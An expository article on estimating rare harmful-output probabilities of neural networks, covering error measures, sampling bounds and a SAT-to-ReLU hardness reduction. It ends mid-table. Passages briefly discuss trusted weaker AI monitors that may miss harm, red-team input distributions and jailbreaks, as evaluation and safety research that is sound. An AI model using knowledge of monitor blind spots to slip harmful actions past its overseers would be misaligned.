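# Additive and multiplicative error in estimating very small output probabilities of neural networks

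## The probability to be estimated and two ways to measure error

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a machine-learning model gives a kind of output that is too rare to show up in ordinary testing. The model is usually a neural network, a function with very many parameters tuned on examples. The output is usually something the developer hopes never to see, such as working instructions for a weapon. Computer scientists had already studied much the same problem in the early 1990s for Bayesian networks, which are probability models made of many linked variables, and found that even approximate answers can be hard to compute.

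The difficulty of estimating a neural network's output probability depends on how error is measured. Getting an estimate that is almost certainly within one ten-thousandth of the true probability takes little computation. But a fast method that came within a factor of two of the true probability for every network, however small that probability, would also solve a large class of search problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

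### The quantity p

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, state the problem in terms of a model $M$, which turns an input $x$ into an output $M(x)$, and an input distribution $D$, which fixes how likely each input is. A detector $C$ reads the output and returns 1 if the output has the property in question and 0 if it does not. The rare-output probability is

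$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,],$$

the chance that a random input from $D$ leads to an output that sets off the detector.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, uses an AI engineering assistant as its running example. The assistant takes a project description and suggests an action, and a detector flags actions that would cause large-scale harm. The Center suggests using a weaker, more trusted AI system as the detector and giving it extra time to check each action, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make one that is reliable enough. So $p$ measures only how often outputs are flagged. If the detector misses some kind of harm, even a perfect estimate of $p$ leaves that harm out.

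The choice of $D$ matters just as much, because an estimate for one distribution may not apply to another. $D$ could be the inputs a chatbot ordinarily receives, or the inputs produced by a red team, a group that searches for inputs that make the model misbehave. The Alignment Research Center treats the red team's whole procedure as a distribution, so $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds. That chance can be positive even if no attempt has ever succeeded.

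Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. The definition covers this case if we count the random numbers the model uses as part of the input $x$. For a fixed query, $p$ is then the probability of a harmful reply, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the query's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

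The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* simplifies the setup further for theoretical work by merging the network and detector into a single function. Its input is a string of $n$ bits, with every string equally likely. If the function outputs only 0 or 1, then $p$ is the number of strings that give 1, divided by $2^n$. The smallest possible nonzero value of $p$ is therefore $2^{-n}$.

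Very small values of $p$ matter because companies run these models on so many inputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a $10^{-6}$ probability of harmful output per query will produce one harmful output a day on average if it receives a million queries a day. TechRound, a trade site, reported that ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day by July 2025, a figure OpenAI confirmed. At that volume, even a $p$ of $10^{-9}$ means two or three harmful outputs a day on average. Evaluation sets are much smaller, typically hundreds or thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues note. Rare inputs can also become common after release. Wu and Hilton give the example of jailbreaks, prompts people write to get a model past its safety training.

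### Additive and relative error

Write $\hat p$ for the number that an estimation method returns. Additive error is the distance between estimate and truth, $|\hat p - p|$. A guarantee of additive error $\varepsilon$ means that

$$p - \varepsilon \;\le\; \hat p \;\le\; p + \varepsilon.$$

Relative error, also called multiplicative error, is the factor between estimate and truth. A guarantee of factor $c$, for some $c$ greater than 1, means that

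$$\frac{p}{c} \;\le\; \hat p \;\le\; c\,p.$$

Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, defines additive and multiplicative error in the form used with Paul Dagum and Michael Luby's hardness results for Bayesian networks. The multiplicative definition uses a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon = 1$ corresponds to a factor of two. Another common convention defines relative error by $|\hat p - p| \le \varepsilon p$. The two conventions barely differ for small $\varepsilon$, but at $\varepsilon = 1$ only the relative-error convention accepts an estimate of zero for every possible $p$.

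Most practical estimation methods make random choices, such as which inputs to try, and unlucky choices can produce a bad estimate. Their guarantees therefore include a confidence parameter $\delta$. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, require the estimate to lie within the stated relative error with probability at least $1 - \delta$, and the additive version works the same way. With $\delta = 0.01$, each run has at most a 1% chance of missing the error bound. This probability is over the method's random choices on a given network, not over different networks.

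The table shows which estimates satisfy an additive guarantee of $10^{-4}$ and which satisfy a factor-of-2 guarantee, for three true values of $p$. No range goes below zero because a probability cannot be negative.

| True value of p | Within an additive error of 10⁻⁴ | Within a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.0009 to 0.0011 | 0.0005 to 0.002 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0 to 0.000100001 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
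| 0 | 0 to 0.0001 | 0 only |

At $p = 10^{-3}$ the additive guarantee is tighter, since it keeps the estimate within 10% of the truth. At $p = 10^{-9}$ it is almost uninformative. A service with 2.5 billion queries a day would produce 2.5 bad outputs a day on average, but the additive guarantee allows any estimate from 0 to about 250,000. The factor-of-2 guarantee limits the estimate to between 1.25 and 5.

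A little algebra locates the changeover. An additive guarantee of $\varepsilon$ also delivers factor $c$ as long as

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{c}{c-1}\,\varepsilon,$$

because $p - \varepsilon$ is then at least $p/c$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and $c = 2$ the changeover comes at $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Below that value the additive range reaches down past $p/2$, and once $p$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$ it takes in zero. The conversion in the other direction always works: an estimate within a factor $c$ of the truth has an additive error of at most $(c-1)p$, which is tiny whenever $p$ is. For rare outputs, then, relative accuracy is the stronger demand.

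An estimator that always outputs zero, whatever the network, shows how far the two measures can differ. Its additive error is exactly $p$, so the error shrinks as the bad output gets rarer. When $p = 10^{-9}$, the error is a hundred thousand times smaller than the guarantee in the table allows. But its relative error is infinite for every positive $p$, because multiplying zero by any finite factor still gives zero.

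Real methods can also give an estimate of 0. Wu and Hilton observe that if $p$ is far below $1/n$, the average over $n$ random samples is almost always 0. This average therefore cannot be used to distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

The same issue arises when researchers score estimates against known answers. Wu and Hilton consider a true probability of $10^{-100}$ and an estimate of $10^{-10}$. The squared difference is about $10^{-20}$, so the estimate looks very accurate, although it is too high by a factor of $10^{90}$. They therefore chose a score that depends only on the ratio between the true probability and the estimate. Jones and colleagues report both the average absolute difference and the average difference between logarithms. They use logarithms to detect errors in small probabilities and plain differences to detect errors in large ones.

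When $p$ is 0, both ends of the factor range, $p/c$ and $cp$, are also 0, so the only estimate that meets the guarantee is 0. When $p$ is positive, both ends are positive, so an estimate of 0 fails. A factor guarantee, unlike an additive one, therefore requires a method to return 0 when $p$ is 0 and a positive number otherwise, even if $c$ is a million. The estimate then shows whether any input that $D$ might produce can set off the detector. With 100 random input bits, this can require distinguishing 0 from $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$.

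### Satisfiability and NP-hardness

That yes-or-no question is already hard when the function is nothing more than a formula of logic. The Alignment Research Center uses this one, in which each of five variables can be true or false:

$$(x_1 \lor \lnot x_3 \lor x_4) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor x_3 \lor \lnot x_5) \land (x_2 \lor \lnot x_4 \lor x_5)$$

The symbol $\lor$ stands for "or", $\land$ for "and" and $\lnot$ for "not". The formula is true when every bracket contains at least one true item. Setting all five variables to true makes every bracket true, so the formula is satisfiable. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some true/false assignment makes a given formula true. Some formulas, such as $x_1 \land \lnot x_1$, have no such assignment.

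This formula is small enough that we can also count its satisfying assignments. Five variables have $2^5 = 32$ assignments. Each bracket fails for one setting of its three variables, which rules out 4 of the 32. No assignment fails two brackets at once, because any two brackets need opposite values of some variable to fail. So 12 assignments fail and 20 succeed, and a random assignment satisfies the formula with probability 20/32, or 5/8. This probability has the same form as $p$, where the random assignment corresponds to the input and the formula corresponds to the network and detector combined. An unsatisfiable formula has $p = 0$. A formula over $n$ variables with a single satisfying assignment has $p = 2^{-n}$.

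Trying every assignment quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. A formula with 100 variables has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ assignments, and a computer that checked a billion of them each second would need about 40 trillion years. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length $n$. For example, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps would need a million steps for an input of length 100. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that solves every case of SAT.

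A proposed solution to SAT, on the other hand, is easy to check by substituting the values and evaluating the formula. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-hard, by showing how to translate any problem in NP into a formula. A problem whose answer is a number, such as estimating $p$, is also NP-hard if a fast way to compute the number would give a fast way to decide SAT.

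The question of P versus NP, which is still open, asks whether NP-hard problems have fast algorithms. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If P equals NP, SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm. Huggins says that complexity theorists believe P and NP differ. In practice, a proof that a task is NP-hard is a reason to stop looking for a fast method that always works.

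### Worst-case guarantees

A worst-case guarantee holds for every network of a given size, whatever its weights. For relative error, it requires a method that takes any network $M$, runs in time polynomial in the size of $M$, and returns an estimate within a factor $c$ of $p$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The guarantee fails if the estimate falls outside that factor with probability greater than $\delta$ on even one network. Some worst-case guarantees are easy to obtain. For example, random sampling has one for additive error, and it requires no knowledge of how the network works inside.

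A worst-case guarantee for every network has to cover networks built to be difficult, even if they don't resemble anything a company would train. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) gives such a construction for ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The construction turns a Boolean formula into a network and matches each true/false assignment with one input point. The network outputs 0 at that point exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula, so counting the zeros among those points means counting the satisfying assignments.

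We can therefore conclude little about any one network from a proof of NP-hardness. For example, if the last layer ignores its input and always outputs 0, anyone who inspects that layer can see that $p$ is 0. The textbook section *Probabilistic Inference* likewise notes that the hardness results for Bayesian networks describe the worst case, and that real problems often have structure an algorithm can exploit, such as variables that do not influence one another.

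## What random sampling guarantees and what it costs

Random sampling treats the network as a black box. The tester draws $N$ inputs independently from $D$, runs the network and the detector on each one, and counts the hits, which are the runs that set off the detector. The estimate $\hat p$ is the number of hits divided by $N$. The number of runs needed depends heavily on whether the additive or the multiplicative error has to be small.

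### Additive error

Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that, whatever the value of $p$,

$$\Pr[\,|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\,] \;\le\; 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

To prove the bound, let $X$ be 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding showed that the average value of $e^{s(X-p)}$ is at most $e^{s^2/8}$ for every $s > 0$ and every $p$. Because the runs are independent, the average value of $e^{sN(\hat p - p)}$ is at most $e^{Ns^2/8}$. A positive quantity rarely exceeds a large multiple of its average (Markov's inequality), so the chance that $\hat p - p$ reaches $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{Ns^2/8 - sN\varepsilon}$. Setting $s = 4\varepsilon$ minimizes this bound, giving $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. The same argument gives the same bound for underestimates, and adding the two bounds produces the factor of 2.

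Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $N$ gives the number of runs that suffices for an additive guarantee:

$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 18,400 runs. The formula does not include $p$ or the size of the network, so the same number of runs is enough for a network with ten units and for one with a trillion parameters, although each run takes longer on the larger network. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, sampling therefore meets the additive guarantee in polynomial time on every network.

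Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra runs. Cutting $\delta$ from 5% to one in a million raises the count only to about 72,500. Older analyses did not make this obvious. Chavez and Cooper (1990), in *A Randomized Approximation Analysis of Logic Sampling*, used Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of the estimate, and arrived at $1/(4\delta\varepsilon^2)$ runs in the notation used here. Their formula gives 50,000 runs at $\delta = 0.05$ but 2.5 billion at one in a million.

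Each further decimal place of precision multiplies the number of runs by 100, and an additive error of $10^{-4}$ takes 184 million runs. *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average* (Canetti, Even and Goldreich, 1994) proves that this growth is unavoidable for any method that can only query the function, even one that chooses each query based on earlier answers. For any such method, some function with outputs 0 and 1 requires on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ queries. The proof compares functions that give 1 on a fraction $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ of inputs with functions that give 1 on a fraction $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$. An accurate method has to tell these two kinds apart, but a short list of answers is nearly as likely to come from one as from the other.

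The hard functions in that proof have $p$ near one half, where the outcomes vary most. Outcomes vary less when the output is rare, which makes a given additive error easier to achieve. Wu and Kawai (2025) note in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* that Hoeffding's sample count can be larger than necessary when $p$ is small.

### Relative error

Bernstein's inequality takes the size of $p$ into account. Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013), in *Optimal Monte Carlo integration with fixed relative precision*, state it in a form that implies

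$$\Pr[\hat p \ge p + a] \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{Na^2}{2(p + a/3)}\right), \qquad \Pr[\hat p \le p - a] \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{Na^2}{2p}\right).$$

Because $p$ is in the denominator, a given error $a$ becomes less likely as $p$ shrinks. But a relative guarantee requires $a = \varepsilon p$, and then the allowed error shrinks too. Substituting it makes both exponents at least $\tfrac38 N\varepsilon^2 p$ in size, for $\varepsilon$ up to 1, so $N = \tfrac83 \ln(2/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2 p)$ runs suffice. Dagum and Chavez use a slightly more generous count, which they call the zero-one estimator theorem:

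$$N = \frac{4\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 p}.$$

For $p = 10^{-9}$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about $6 \times 10^{10}$ runs, even though accuracy within 50% is a modest requirement.

The expected number of hits is $Np = 4\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, which is 59 in this example and doesn't depend on $p$. With $h$ expected hits, the actual number typically varies by about $\sqrt h$, so the relative error is around $1/\sqrt h$. The tester needs a few dozen hits, and each one takes $1/p$ runs on average.

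To get reference values for their experiments, Wu and Hilton had to run their small language models on $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each model and input distribution. They used the results for probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. At $10^{-5}$, that many runs produce about 43,000 hits and a typical error of half a percent. At $10^{-9}$, they produce about four hits and a typical error near 50%, so the reference values for the smallest probabilities are rough.

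To compute $N$ from the formula, the tester must already know $p$, the probability being estimated. The usual remedy, which Dagum and Chavez discuss, is to replace $p$ with a lower bound that is quick to compute. But in many Bayesian networks with $n$ variables, the best such bound is on the order of $2^{-n}$, which can make $N$ too large by an exponential factor. Dagum and Chavez also point out that $N$ is finite only if $p$ is above zero, and that deciding whether $p$ is above zero is NP-hard for Bayesian networks.

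Gajek and colleagues prove that no single $N$, however large, avoids the problem for all networks. For any $N$, a network with $p = 1/(100N)$ and one with $p = 1/(1000N)$ will both nearly always produce no hits and so get the same estimate, but no number is within 50% of both probabilities.

### Sampling until enough hits appear

Paul Dagum, Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Sheldon Ross found a way around the circularity, which they published in 2000. Instead of fixing the number of runs, the tester fixes the number of hits and keeps sampling until they have appeared. Huber (2022), in *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables*, sets the method out in three steps:

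1. From $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, compute $k = \lceil 1 + 4(e-2)(1+\varepsilon)\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2 \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
2. Run the network on random inputs until there have been $k$ hits, and let $T$ be the number of runs this took.
3. Return $k/T$. (Huber's own version returns $(k-1)/T$, to ease comparison with a later method.)

The formula for $k$ does not contain $p$ because the wait for a single hit has mean $1/p$ and, when $p$ is small, a standard deviation of almost exactly the same size. If $p$ falls by a factor of a thousand, the mean and standard deviation both grow by that factor, so the relative error of the average of $k$ waits stays at about $1/\sqrt k$.

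For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the rule requires 65 hits. This takes $k/p$ runs on average, which is 6,500 for $p = 0.01$ and 65 billion for $p = 10^{-9}$. A tester who knew $p$ in advance and used the zero-one estimator theorem would plan for 59 expected hits, so not knowing $p$ increases the average number of runs by only about 10%.

Huber later reduced the constant by adding randomness to each waiting time so that the waits follow an exponential distribution exactly. The distribution of the relative error is then the same for every $p$, so one can compute the smallest sufficient $k$ numerically. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this lowers the required number of hits from 1,676 to 661. Little further improvement is possible. Gajek and colleagues proved that for rare events and small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, any method with a relative guarantee needs about $2\ln(1/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2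 p)$ runs on average, and that stopping after a suitable number of hits achieves this.

Sometimes each run can give a tester a score between 0 and 1 instead of just a yes or no. For example, a tester can multiply the probabilities that a language model assigns to the successive pieces of one particular harmful reply to a query, which gives the chance of that reply without sampling it. *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference* (Pradhan and Dagum, 2013) uses a stopping rule in which sampling continues until such scores add up to a fixed total.

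How much this helps depends on the variance $\sigma^2$ of the scores. Jones (2017), in *A New Approximation Scheme for Monte Carlo Applications*, restates a lower bound by Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross under which the average number of runs is at least a constant times

$$\frac{\max(\sigma^2,\, \varepsilon p)\,\ln(2/\delta)}{(\varepsilon p)^2},$$

where $p$ is now the average score. For yes-or-no outcomes with small $p$, $\sigma^2$ is close to $p$ and the expression reduces to $\ln(2/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2 p)$. If the scores hardly vary, the larger term is $\varepsilon p$ and the bound drops to $\ln(2/\delta)/(\varepsilon p)$. That saves a factor of $1/\varepsilon$, but the number of runs still grows in proportion to $1/p$.

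If $p$ is 0, no hit ever occurs and the stopping rule never ends the sampling. Gajek and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that $p$ is positive. A tester who has seen no hits cannot confirm that assumption. When the sampling budget runs out, the tester has a long record of runs without a hit but no estimate with a relative guarantee.

### No hits at all

Even if $N$ independent runs produce no hits, they give an upper bound on the true probability $p$. The chance of no hits is $(1-p)^N$, which is at most $e^{-pN}$. This is below 5% whenever $p$ exceeds $(\ln 20)/N$, or about $3/N$, so $3/N$ is a 95% upper confidence bound on $p$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At confidence level $1-\delta$, the bound is $\ln(1/\delta)/N$, which gives about $4.6/N$ at 99% confidence.

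The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a valid bound. It is not the probability that $p$ lies below $3/N$, which would also depend on prior beliefs about the network. The procedure must also include a plan for hits, since otherwise a tester could discard records with hits and report only clean ones. One hit raises the bound to about $4.7/N$, and two hits to about $6.3/N$. With the plan fixed in advance, the tester has an upper-bound guarantee, which means only that, with 95% confidence, $p$ does not exceed the reported number.

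After 3 million clean runs, the rule of three gives $p \le 10^{-6}$, which is much tighter than the margin of about 0.0008 from Hoeffding's inequality with $\delta = 0.05$. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it has to hold even when $p$ is near one half, and a clean record already shows that $p$ is far below that.

Random sampling's guarantees are weak at the scale of ChatGPT's traffic. If an evaluation finds no harmful outputs in 1,000 queries, the upper bound on their probability is 0.003, which would allow 7.5 million harmful outputs a day. Lowering the bound to $10^{-9}$ takes 3 billion queries with no harmful outputs, all drawn independently from the same distribution as the real traffic.

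### Thresholds and mixed guarantees

Often the tester only needs to know whether $p$ is acceptably small, not its exact value. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool for this question. The user supplies a threshold $\tau$ and a gap. With error probability at most $\delta$, the tool must answer "yes" if $p$ is at or below $\tau$ and "no" if $p$ exceeds $\tau$ by more than the gap. Inside the gap, either answer is allowed. Any sampling method needs such a gap, because no finite number of runs can reliably distinguish $p = \tau$ from values of $p$ arbitrarily close above it.

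Suppose the threshold is $\tau$ and the tester wants to distinguish $p \le \tau$ from $p \ge 2\tau$. A natural test is to make $N$ runs and answer "yes" if $\hat p$ is below $1.5\tau$. An error then requires $\hat p$ to miss $p$ by at least $\tau/2$. Putting $a = \tau/2$ into Bernstein's inequality, with $p = \tau$ for the wrong "no" and $p = 2\tau$ for the wrong "yes", bounds the chance of either error by $e^{-N\tau/16}$. (Smaller values of $p$ make a wrong "no" less likely, and larger values make a wrong "yes" less likely.) So

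$$N = \frac{16\ln(1/\delta)}{\tau}$$

runs suffice. At $\delta = 0.05$ that is $48/\tau$, or 48 million runs for a threshold of one in a million.

No test based on sampled outputs can do this with far fewer runs. At $p = 0$ every record is clean, so a reliable test must nearly always return "yes" on a clean record. But at $p = 2\tau$ a clean record still occurs with probability about $e^{-2\tau N}$, and the test will then probably return a wrong "yes". Keeping both errors below 5% requires at least about $1.5/\tau$ runs. The simple test above uses about thirty times as many, but its number of runs also scales as $1/\tau$.

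The number of runs needed grows quickly as the gap narrows. Separating $\tau$ from $(1+\gamma)\tau$, for $\gamma$ below 1, takes on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/(\gamma^2\tau)$ runs. Baluta and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 0.1, a gap of 0.001 and $\delta = 0.01$. The direct approach, which estimates $p$ to within half the gap, takes over 55 million runs by their formula. At 70.9 milliseconds per run for a 152-layer image classifier, they calculate that this would take more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor. Much of this comes from a loose formula. Hoeffding's inequality reduces the count to about 10.6 million runs, and Bernstein's to about 3.7 million, or about 73 hours. PROVERO instead saves runs by varying the thresholds and gaps it tests internally, so it can often stop early when $p$ is far from the user's threshold.

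At the same speed, the 59 billion runs needed for a relative guarantee at $p = 10^{-9}$ would take one processor about 130 years. The runs are independent, so ten thousand processors could finish them in about five days.

A mixed guarantee lets the tester ask for an estimate without having to chase arbitrarily small probabilities. The allowed error is $a = \varepsilon p + \tau$, where $\tau$ now acts as a floor. Well above the floor the estimate has relative accuracy of about $\varepsilon$, and below it an additive error of roughly $\tau$ is acceptable. Since $p$ is at most $a/\varepsilon$, the denominator $2(p + a/3)$ in Bernstein's inequality is at most $8a/(3\varepsilon)$ for $\varepsilon$ up to 1. The exponent is then at least $\tfrac38 N\varepsilon a$ in size, and $a$ is at least $\tau$, so

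$$N = \frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}{3\,\varepsilon\,\tau}$$

runs are enough. This number is known in advance, holds for every $p$ including 0, and removes the circularity.

The table compares the counts when the scale of interest is $10^{-9}$, with $\delta = 0.05$ throughout and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ for relative accuracy.

| Aim | Sufficient number of runs | Runs at a scale of 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Additive error of at most τ | ln(2/δ) / (2τ²) | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
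| Relative error of at most ε, with p known to be at least τ | 4 ln(2/δ) / (ε²τ) | 5.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Telling p ≤ τ from p ≥ 2τ | 16 ln(1/δ) / τ | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Error of at most εp + τ | 8 ln(2/δ) / (3ετ) | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| Upper bound of τ, if no hits occur | ln(1/δ) / τ | 3.0 × 10⁹ |

The additive guarantee needs by far the most samples here, because it requires an error of at most $10^{-9}$ even when $p$ is one half. Few people would want that, and the mixed guarantee, which drops this requirement, needs about ninety million times fewer samples. In the other rows, the number of samples is a moderate constant divided by $\tau$. The constant depends on the kind of guarantee, and the right kind depends on the decision at hand, but the number of samples depends mainly on the smallest probability that the tester must distinguish from zero. If the tester knows which inputs are likely to cause the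 rare output, sampling them more often can make hits more frequent and so reduce the number of samples needed.

Under a relative guarantee with no floor, the tester can return 0 only after ruling out the smallest possible nonzero probability. For a function of $n$ random bits, that probability is $2^{-n}$, so ruling it out with 95% confidence takes about $3 \times 2^n$ runs in which the event never occurs. Trying every input once would take only a third as many runs.

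## Why a relative guarantee near zero would solve satisfiability

Sampling takes this long because it uses only the network's outputs. A method that also uses the weights can be much faster on some networks. But a fast method with a relative guarantee for every network would decide whether any given logical formula is satisfiable, because a simple procedure converts a formula into a network of about the same size.

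### From a formula to a network

The recipe starts from formulas that, like the earlier example, are an AND of clauses. Each clause is an OR of three literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. Satisfiability remains NP-hard for formulas in this form, called 3-CNF (conjunctive normal form).

*Reluplex* (2017), a paper by Guy Katz and colleagues on checking networks for unsafe outputs, shows how to encode a satisfiability problem as a neural network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and ReLU units compute the logical operations.

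| Operation | Expression | Value on 0/1 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| NOT x | 1 − x | 1 if x is 0, otherwise 0 |
| q₁ OR q₂ OR q₃ | 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) | 0 if all three are 0, otherwise 1 |
| y₁ AND … AND yₖ | max(0, y₁ + … + yₖ − (k − 1)) | 1 if all k are 1, otherwise 0 |

In the OR row, the ReLU keeps the result at 1 even when two or three literals are true. For AND, *Reluplex* just adds the clause values and requires the total to equal the number of clauses. The extra ReLU in the table ensures that the network's output is always 0 or 1.

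The pieces simplify when combined. For clause $j$, let $r_j$ be $\max(0,\, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$, which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The whole network then computes

$$\max(0,\; 1 - r_1 - r_2 - \dots - r_k).$$

For the formula $(x_1 \lor \lnot x_3 \lor x_4) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor x_3 \lor \lnot x_5) \land (x_2 \lor \lnot x_4 \lor x_5)$, the three hidden units are

$$r_1 = \max(0,\, x_3 - x_1 - x_4), \quad r_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 + x_5 - x_3 - 1), \quad r_3 = \max(0,\, x_4 - x_2 - x_5).$$

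The table shows the network on five of its 32 possible inputs.

| x₁ x₂ x₃ x₄ x₅ | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A formula with $k$ clauses needs $k$ hidden units and one output unit, and writing the network down takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

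Let the input distribution $D$ be $n$ independent fair coin flips, one for each variable, and let the network accept an input if it outputs 1. Then $p$ is the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^n$. For the example formula, this is 20/32, or 0.625.

Computing $p$ exactly is therefore at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) use the *Reluplex* construction to prove that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete. The class #P contains the problems of counting solutions that are easy to check, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as any of them. The paper calls the unsafe fraction of inputs the violation rate, which equals $p$ when inputs are uniformly distributed. But safety decisions rarely require an exact value, so it matters more whether a rough estimate is easier to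 compute.

### How a rough estimate decides satisfiability

Suppose a fast method estimates $p$ within some factor $c$ for every network. Anyone who has it can decide satisfiability in three steps:

1. Build the network from the formula.
2. Run the method on the network, with $n$ random bits as the input.
3. Answer "satisfiable" if the estimate is positive and "unsatisfiable" if it is 0.

The answer is always right because a factor guarantee forces the estimate to be 0 when $p$ is 0 and positive otherwise. For the example formula, a method with a factor of 1,000 could return any probability from 0.000625 to 1. Such a loose estimate is nearly useless as a probability, but it still proves that the formula is satisfiable because it is positive.

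Because satisfiability is NP-hard, the same method would also solve many problems outside logic. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other.

Allowing a larger error factor doesn't make the problem much easier, even if the network's acceptance probability $p$ is known to be positive. Suppose a combined network runs $t$ copies of the original on independent random inputs and accepts only if every copy accepts. It accepts with probability $p^t$. If an estimate of $p^t$ is within a factor $c$, its $t$-th root is within a factor $c^{1/t}$ of $p$. With $c = 1{,}000$, 20 copies reduce the factor to 1.41 and 700 copies reduce it to 1.01. So a fast method that estimated every network's acceptance probability within a factor of 1,000 would give a fast method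 that estimated it within 1%.

### Randomised methods

If a randomised estimator fails with probability $\delta$ below one half, the three steps above give the right answer more often than not, and a majority vote over repeated runs makes errors as rare as desired. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error on every input. A polynomial-time randomised estimator would therefore put satisfiability, and so all of NP, in BPP.

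The estimator can also be used to find a satisfying assignment. We fix $x_1$ to 1 and estimate the acceptance probability over the remaining bits. If the estimate is positive, we keep $x_1 = 1$; otherwise we set $x_1 = 0$. We then do the same for each remaining variable in turn. After $n$ estimates every variable has a value, and we evaluate the formula to check whether the assignment satisfies it.

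If the algorithm answers "satisfiable" only after this final check succeeds, it never gives that answer for an unsatisfiable formula. For a satisfiable formula, it gives that answer at least half the time, provided that each estimate is repeated enough to reduce its failure probability to $1/(2n)$. Problems with this kind of one-sided algorithm form the class RP. Every problem in RP is also in NP, because a sequence of random choices that leads to a "yes" proves that the answer is yes. A fast randomised estimator would therefore imply NP = RP. According to Huggins, complexity theorists believe that RP = P, so they would expect NP = RP to be false, just as they expect P = NP to be false.

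The search works for any network that takes random bits, including those not built from formulas. If a method had a relative guarantee for every such network, a tester would need only $n$ further estimates to find an input that triggers the detector, however rare such inputs are.

### When p is never exactly zero

The argument so far relies only on the difference between zero and a positive number. A language model that picks its words at random typically gives almost every reply a positive probability, so $p$ may never be exactly 0. Relative estimates might be easy when $p$ is always positive.

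A small change to the network shows that they are not. Start with a formula $F$ over $n$ variables and add a bit $b$ and $m$ padding bits $z_1, \dots, z_m$, all of them fair coin flips. The new network accepts in two cases:

- $b = 0$ and $x$ satisfies $F$, whatever the padding bits are; or
- $b = 1$ and every bit of $x$ and $z$ is 1.

It needs only one ReLU unit more than the original:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - b - \sum_j r_j\Big) + \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_i x_i + \sum_i z_i - n - m\Big).$$

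The second case covers exactly one input. In the first case, each satisfying assignment of $F$ counts $2^m$ times, once for each setting of the padding bits. If $F$ has $S$ satisfying assignments,

$$p = \frac{2^m S + 1}{2^{\,n+m+1}}.$$

This probability is always positive. It equals $2^{-(n+m+1)}$ if $F$ is unsatisfiable and is at least $2^m + 1$ times as large if $F$ is satisfiable. The table gives the values for $n = 5$ and $m = 2$, where the network has 256 possible inputs.

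| Satisfying assignments of F | Accepted inputs | Estimates within a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 256 | 0.5/256 to 2/256 |
| 1 | 5 of 256 | 2.5/256 to 10/256 |
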